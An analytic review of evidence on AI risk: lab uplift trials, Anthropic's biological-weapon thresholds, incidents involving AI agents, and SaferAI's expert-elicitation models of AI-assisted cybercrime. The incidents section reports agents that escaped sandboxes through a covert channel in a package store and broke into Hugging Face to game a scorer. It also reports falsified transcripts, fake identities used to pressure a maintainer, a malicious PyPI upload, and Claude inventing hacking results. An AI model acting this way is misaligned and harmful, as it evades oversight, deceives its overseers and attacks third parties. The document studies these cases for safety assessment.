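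Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This result is suggestive at best, because the researchers tested only for a benefit and did not adjust for testing several tasks, and because leaving out people who missed sessions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. But they do suggest that AI helped people start tasks and get further, even if it did not help them finish.

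In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that gain applied to each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The actual completion rates did not show such compounding, but there were too few completions to conclude much from this.

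### Written questions and work on a computer

Models of the same generation did far better on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of practical virology troubleshooting on which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much models help novices with work on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered difficult biology questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, did longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

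With assistance, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biological coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
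| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first four rows are average scores from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two are shares of people who succeeded in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Experts who worked without AI scored 22.2% and 31.0% on the two sets of questions, and the assisted novices beat them on both.

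AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks, but not on the design task. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it, and they suggest that this removed most of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

### Why the gains shrank in the laboratory

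One explanation is that participants lacked practical skills. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy, which people usually learn by watching someone. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because growing cells was the core task on which novices did best. Cloning was largely knowledge work, which required people to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right fragments and chemicals. But the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Part of the failure therefore came from the models' answers to a practical problem, despite their high scores on written tests.

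Novices also had trouble using the models well. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who used them. On questions about molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while assisted novices scored 25.3%. About half of the assisted novices said they were unsure what to believe when models gave different answers. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, though this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

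The trial's low statistical power probably explains some of the gap, since AI may have helped more than the completion rates show, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The confidence interval for the core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62, below the 3.4-fold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks, although that gain is also very uncertain. In this trial, a person and a model together achieved much less than the model's separate scores suggested.

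### Anthropic's judgements of newer models

Anthropic applies two thresholds to its models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

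In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence to reach these judgements. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used expert probing, two uplift trials and automated tests. One trial concerned written virology laboratory protocols, and the other concerned a catastrophic scenario. For Mythos 5.1, it used both evaluations run with people and automated tests, including one in which the model designed RNA sequences.

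Models have not always been clearly below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold, so judgements from different months may not use the same standard.

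In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to write a report with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare earths. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

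No report for any model had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was strong at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often cited work that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing ideas.

The figures on time saved are judgements rather than measurements, so they deserve some caution. The participants' answers, in particular, depend on guesses about how they would have managed without AI. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

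Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and doubts these tests would reveal the resulting jump in capability in advance.

That doubt is reasonable if a single weakness limits overall performance, as with the hypothetical agent that has four perfect skills but never completes an attack until someone supplies the fifth. If poor judgement keeps the reports infeasible, a better model or a more skilled user could quickly improve them. Anthropic does look for such weaknesses, which is more informative than an average score, but finding that a weakness remains does not show how close it is to disappearing.

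*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model reduces. These levels would at least record progress on separate bottlenecks before the last one is overcome, but they would require frequent testing. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the risk determination depended on labour-intensive evaluations with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

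The exercise with Mythos 5.2 graded written reports, so it did not show whether the model would help anyone at a laboratory bench. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested this, but with models now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They point to newer AI tools for biology that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the main problems in the cloning task. Users may also have become better at asking for help, and automated laboratory equipment could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

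## Incidents involving agents with real access

Most of the tests so far used stand-ins, such as a harmless virus or a simulated company. AI agents attacked real organisations in several incidents in 2025 and 2026. These show that some combinations work outside a test, but the incidents were not experiments, and much of the evidence comes from the companies whose models were involved.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

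Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude to try to break into organizations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm, and they divided the work among several agents.

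Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself. The hackers chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

Claude's 80% to 90% share of the work does not show how far it would have got alone. An agent told to proceed without asking would have done about as well if the human operators only gave permission, but much worse if they also caught false results and steered the attack.

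The hackers used Claude's programming skills, knowledge of software flaws and ability to sort through stolen data. They supplied the intent, the targets, the software that connected the agents, and hacking tools that were mostly open-source. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills before release, but testing the model alone could not cover what the hackers added. The facts of the incident also come from Anthropic, and Paul, Weiss repeats Anthropic's figures in its summary without checking them.

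### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access. However, the agents could all install software from the same internal package store, Artifactory.

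Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked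 Hugging Face mainly to find clues for tricking the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they had calculated.

The intrusion combined several separate gains.

| What the agents gained | How they gained it |
|---|---|
| A way to communicate | Creating folders in the package store and using the folder names as messages |
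| Internet access | Making the package store send requests to outside sites for them |
| A base outside OpenAI | Taking over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running |
| Hugging Face accounts | Finding 14 users' login credentials exposed on the internet |
| Files from Hugging Face's servers | Uploading a dataset that exploited a previously unknown flaw |
| Control of some servers | Exploiting a second unknown flaw, then using stolen credentials to spread |

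At first, an agent needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to create a folder, and other agents could read the folder's name. These abilities were harmless by themselves, but together they gave the agents a communication channel that OpenAI had not intended. The later steps required considerable hacking skill, so the incident is better evidence about combining individually harmless parts than about combining unreliable skills.

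OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package store connected to it. ExploitGym measures hacking skill one agent at a time. Nobody had tested what thousands of agents would do with a shared store, though there had been warnings. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in the store during training since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In early July, agents used the store so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The managers who handled that failure did not know agents were using the store to exchange messages or understand why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

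The agents eventually ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reports no tampering with the public models or datasets. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

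This is the best documented of the incidents, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators have all published accounts. But the investigators' evidence has weaknesses. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on, to read them. The investigators caught several errors by these AI assistants, including invented differences between two datasets, and could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately deceived them.

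The attacking agents had also falsified some of the records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contained such entries. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused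 to approve the code.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant. For example, a member of the public suspected that some of the code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

The attack on the project required programming, research on real people, persuasion and persistence. The agent had open internet access, so it could register accounts and use Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually does in these tests. AISI had never seen an agent target real people with manipulation, and its ranges measured hacking skill, so a range score is weak evidence about such an attack.

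All seven models had internet access, but they did not all misuse it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Internet access alone was therefore not enough to cause these actions, and the models' tendencies or abilities must also have mattered. But 9 runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. It also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed, so the runs were not independent.

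Errors in the test also contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the challenge by permitted means. These errors cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI established these facts itself after its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. It said METR would carry out an independent review.

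### The role of a supposed simulation

AISI could not tell how far the agents treated the people they targeted as part of the exercise. Anthropic investigated a similar question in September 2026, when it reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

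In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

If that mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. This suggests that pursuing the task had biased the model's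 reading of the evidence.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In another, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The same caution applies to the other incidents, since investigators relied heavily on what agents wrote in their reasoning.

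### Did the groups make the difference?

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues from the GTG-1002, Hugging Face and AISI incidents that safety often fails to compose, meaning that a group of agents may lack a safety property that each member has, or have a dangerous capability that no member has. He gives GTG-1002 as a clear example, because Anthropic's monitoring failed when the hackers divided harmful work among agents. In the Hugging Face incident, he argues, the group made its members both worse behaved and more capable.

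There is good evidence that agents influenced each other's behaviour. OpenAI describes one agent writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack.

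However, those agents were not a random sample. Anderson acknowledges that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents refused to take part. Anderson knew of no evidence that any had tried to stop the group, but according to OpenAI's account, published the same day, some took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data.

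The group also did things that a lone agent could not. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others learn how to cheat, by setting up programs that would report on the scorer to the message board after the agents themselves had stopped.

It is less clear whether the break-in itself needed a group. One agent asked for Hugging Face credentials, a second found them and discovered the first flaw, and a third gained control of a server. Each built on what others had posted, but one agent with enough time might have done all of it. METR believes the group reached some milestones that even long-lived agents probably could not have reached alone. It adds that this is hard to judge without further experiments, and that coordinating may have partly distracted the agents from their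 goals. In Anthropic's four incidents, agents working alone broke into real systems, and in its experiment on searching for flaws, groups did no better per token than separate agents.

Weak containment and missing safeguards are simpler explanations. If the package store had isolated its users, the agents could not have used it to find one another. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

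These explanations are compatible with Anderson's, because a containment failure allowed the group to form. The attack seems to have needed skilled agents, a way out of the sandbox and a lack of monitoring, and removing any one of these might have prevented it. But the agents that started the message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so at least some were unsafe alone, and the incident is not a clear example of safe agents becoming unsafe together. AISI's incident is even weaker evidence of this, because a single agent created the fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that testing and monitoring individual agents can miss harm that a group causes.

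Anderson also wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, because copies of a model tend to fail together. METR's AI assistants did not meet this standard. His prediction that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals is more speculative. The Hugging Face group stayed focused on its test, and Anderson calls the evidence from it mixed.

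### Missing information

Running the same models on the same tasks with and without a message board would be the best way to test whether the group mattered. Outsiders cannot do this because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and METR could not query it.

OpenAI also limited the scope of METR's investigation, excluding how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quotes a letter of 9 September in which Senator Josh Hawley criticised OpenAI's disclosures, saying that the company had "redacted many important details".

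A single incident proves that a combination is possible, but no number of incidents alone shows how common it is. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate from such a list would also require knowing how many comparable runs passed without trouble and how many cases nobody noticed.

Incident rates depend heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The search missed a fourth incident because it did not include all the transcripts with internet access. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two organisations tested different models on different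 tasks and counted different things, so neither rate can be used to predict what would happen elsewhere.

Experiments based on incidents can measure how often models behave harmfully under known conditions. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI case in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But before acting, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. AISI also ran simulations after its incident, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

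## Expert estimates that turn benchmark scores into expected harm

Incident lists cannot supply a rate of harm. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have the same problem with accidents that have rarely or never happened, and they fill the gaps with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists. SaferAI, Touzet and colleagues' research organisation, has applied this approach to AI-assisted cybercrime. Its nine models convert an AI system's results on two hacking benchmarks into an expected cost in dollars per year, which makes them the most developed published attempt to calculate a combined risk from separate scores.

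*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models and their results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

### From a score to a yearly cost

The method has six steps. In the first, the team chooses scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Its example lists allow 560 combinations, of which it kept nine, favouring attacks that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. In the simplest, an amateur redirects a company's invoice payments, and in the most advanced, a state agency steals weapon designs. The others are data theft using purchased passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large power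 companies.

In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

This separates four ways AI could increase harm. It could draw in more criminals, let each of them attack more often, make each attack more likely to work, or increase the damage.

The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. In the fourth, the team assigns each factor a benchmark. The benchmarks include Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change as AI solves harder tasks on its benchmark. They judge how likely an attacker with full access to the AI is to succeed at a given stage if a particular task is the hardest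 the AI can solve reliably.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because each run uses only one expert's estimates, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high results. There would be fewer of these if the computer mixed experts within a run.

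### How the stages combine

Murray and colleagues take their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then

P(success) = P(s1 | B) × P(s2 | s1, B) × P(s3 | s2, B) × ...

Here s1, s2 and so on stand for success at each stage, and B is the AI's result on the benchmark assigned to that stage. This is the product rule for chains, except that every factor AI might affect includes the benchmark result, and each stage depends only on the one before it.

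The second change saves the experts a lot of work, but its justification is incomplete. Murray and colleagues argue that looking one stage back is enough because the attack fails if any stage fails. That is enough only if an attacker cannot reach a stage without passing all the earlier ones. An attacker might copy files from the first computer without spreading to others, so successful copying does not imply successful spreading. This probably matters little in practice, because the experts were supposed to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded.

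Some stages can involve several techniques, which the models combine in three ways. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another works 50%, independently.

- **AND**: the attacker needs both, so the stage succeeds 30% of the time.
- **OR**: either is enough and the attacker can try both, so it succeeds 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3).
- **CHOICE**: either is enough but the attacker can try only one, so it succeeds between 50% and 60% of the time, depending on the choice.

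These three cases cover much of what a single average or product of scores leaves out. The analyst has to use knowledge of the attack, not the benchmark, to decide which case applies.

### The ransomware model without AI

Murray and colleagues publish full figures for one scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in the firms' internet-facing software. The group steals data from the firms, encrypts their files and demands a ransom.

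The estimate of how many such groups exist itself rests on a chain of assumptions. The team starts with 700 criminal crews that rent ransomware from larger gangs. It assumes that about 200 are the right size, that 40% of those attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

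The team had three estimates of the number of attempts a year: 150 based on a group's working capacity, 350 based on past success rates, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. However, the two higher estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed, whereas the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, they rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range. The inputs are therefore inconsistent, though the choice of 200 may still be reasonable because the team gave most weight to the capacity estimate.

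The 6.4% comes from nine stages that can fail.

| Stage | Most likely success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keeping control remotely | 90% | 80% to 100% |
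| Sending the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

Each stage has at least a 50% chance of success, yet about 15 in 16 attempts fail. A successful attempt causes an average of about $815,000 in damage. Recovery costs account for $650,000 of this, and ransom accounts for the other $165,000, because 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times, at a total cost of roughly $100 million.

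### What AI adds

The appendix also gives estimates for AI at two levels. "State of the art" means the best benchmark results the team had in late 2025, and "saturated" means the AI solves even the hardest tasks chosen from both benchmarks. The table shows the most likely value of each factor, and the factors in each column are multiplied as in the baseline.

| Factor | Without AI | State of the art, 2025 | Saturated |
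|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Other four stages combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **All stages** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
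| Damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| **Yearly harm, by multiplication** | **$104m** | **$246m** | **$555m** |

No stage improves by more than 17 percentage points and the number of groups does not double, but the total rises more than fivefold. If the estimates are right, moderate gains could combine into a large one in this way, and an evaluator who looked at only one row would see little cause for alarm.

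The team kept the other four stages at their baseline values because it did not ask for new estimates where the baseline was already 85% or higher. In the published simulation, however, the most likely success rate for sending data out rises from 85% to 91%, and the rate for exploring the network falls from 85% to 81%. No expert estimated either change, so both appear to be side effects of fitting curves to the ranges.

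The simulation gives different totals from the table. Its most likely yearly harm is $103 million for the AI of 2025 and $196 million for saturated AI. The $103 million is not directly comparable with the baseline of about $100 million, so their closeness does not show that AI adds almost no harm. The baseline is the product of separate most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, which usually lies well below such a product. The simulation's 90% range for the AI of 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200.

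### Nine experts, and five simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine took part. Each expert assessed ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of these 50 cases, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated again. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

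In the experts' arguments, much of the risk depended on things other than hacking skill. Some said the hardest part of joining the ransomware trade is being accepted by an established gang, which AI does not help with. At least one gang demanded a deposit. The experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at the persuasion needed to negotiate a ransom. In older models most abilities rose together, but newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work but little better at writing than earlier models. If abilities no longer rise together, a hacking score is less useful for predicting how well a model would handle the rest of an attack.

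The experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of groups. This may be partly because only probabilities have an upper limit. Some answers were also questionable. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer at all five levels.

The team could not repeat this process for all nine scenarios, so it used simulated experts for the other eight. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked each persona for estimates in a single round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The AI figures in the ransomware table also come from these personas.

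On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If one panel's figures for groups, attempts and damage were each 60% below another's, its total would be about one-sixteenth as large. In some cases, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

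The simulated experts were also less consistent than the humans. They sometimes said that a more capable AI would help an attacker less (the table shows this for running malicious code), even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker AI could. They agreed with one another more than the humans did, but the five were personas of one model, with the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

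The methodology paper reports more favourable results. The simulated experts could judge from descriptions how hard Cybench tasks were, and they gave higher risk estimates for stronger attackers. Their estimates were also close to those of one of two groups of human experts. In another test, the team planted three false probabilities, with false reasons, among the twelve that a human reviewer was checking, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer. None of these tests compared an estimate of AI's effect with what attackers later achieved.

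Lorenz and Fritz (2026) extend the idea in *Scalable Delphi*, proposing language models as stand-ins for expert panels generally. They argue that the models may have absorbed enough from research and threat reports to give useful probabilities, particularly when they receive the same evidence a human panel would. The low cost would let analysts assess far more risks, but in SaferAI's results the stand-ins were weakest on the quantities, which contributed the most to the difference between the two totals.

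### Results across the nine scenarios

Estimated risk with the AI of 2025 was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to research victims and write personal emails. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

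In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated risk fell. One reason is that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The other is a statistical side effect. The models summarise many quantities with a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the limits are 1 and 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. Estimated risk drops by about a quarter, even though the expert never suggested that AI would deter anyone. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges. The same effect could have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

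The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and considers them more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. This is sensible, but the comparisons also need caution because the fitting method alone can turn an estimated increase into a decrease.

### Two benchmarks for every skill

The ransomware model links ransom negotiation to Cybench, although neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion. The reasoning is that Cybench's cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attacker could encrypt files, which might affect the negotiation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for negotiation or for spreading through a network.

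The problem is worse for invoice fraud, the scenario with the largest increase. The simulated experts based that increase on what they knew about AI-written emails, which no score in the model measures. The benchmark result mostly indicates which generation of AI is involved, so a new system that was far more persuasive but no better at hacking would leave the estimate unchanged.

The obvious remedy is to base each factor on several benchmarks, but the number of estimates grows quickly. If each benchmark has five levels, an expert makes five estimates per factor with one benchmark, 25 with two and 125 with three, because the expert has to consider every combination. The team suggests estimating a few underlying abilities from many benchmarks and basing the factors on those. For now, the models combine scores across stages but not within a stage, so they cannot represent a stage that needs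 both hacking and persuasion.

### A reference point from 2025

The models require a single "hardest task the AI can solve", but real systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from an OpenAI system that solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on the team's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks. The team added the ranks to get 113, noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. If a stage of an attack needs the skill behind task 41, the converted score wrongly implies that the system lacks it.

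The conversion also affected the comparison between human and simulated experts. The human experts had estimated fewer levels, so the team had to use a different task to represent current AI. The paper gives that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is right, the team should have chosen the task ranked third under its rule, and the human estimates for 2025 are based on a stronger system than the score supports.

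The reference model for Cybench was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. Models are much more capable attackers now than they were in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took control of AISI's hardest range in all 12 of its runs. The saturated column is therefore probably a better guide to the present than the middle column.

The experts estimated the effect of hypothetical systems at several capability levels, so an analyst can enter a new score without asking them again. This works only up to the benchmark's hardest task. Two systems that both solve that task produce the same estimate, even if one is much better at hacking. Murray and colleagues therefore require benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum. Once a benchmark no longer meets that condition, someone has to choose a harder one and repeat the elicitation. With AI models improving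 as fast as they did in 2026, a panel that needs a month per scenario would struggle to keep up.

### Required stages and shared defences

In every scenario, the attack succeeds only if all its stages do. The ransomware model therefore counts an attack as a failure if the group steals a firm's data but cannot encrypt its files, although some gangs now extort money with stolen data alone. If encryption were optional, the baseline success rate would be 8% instead of 6.4%. The models also leave out safeguards on the AI and any improvement in defences, both of which would lower the risk.

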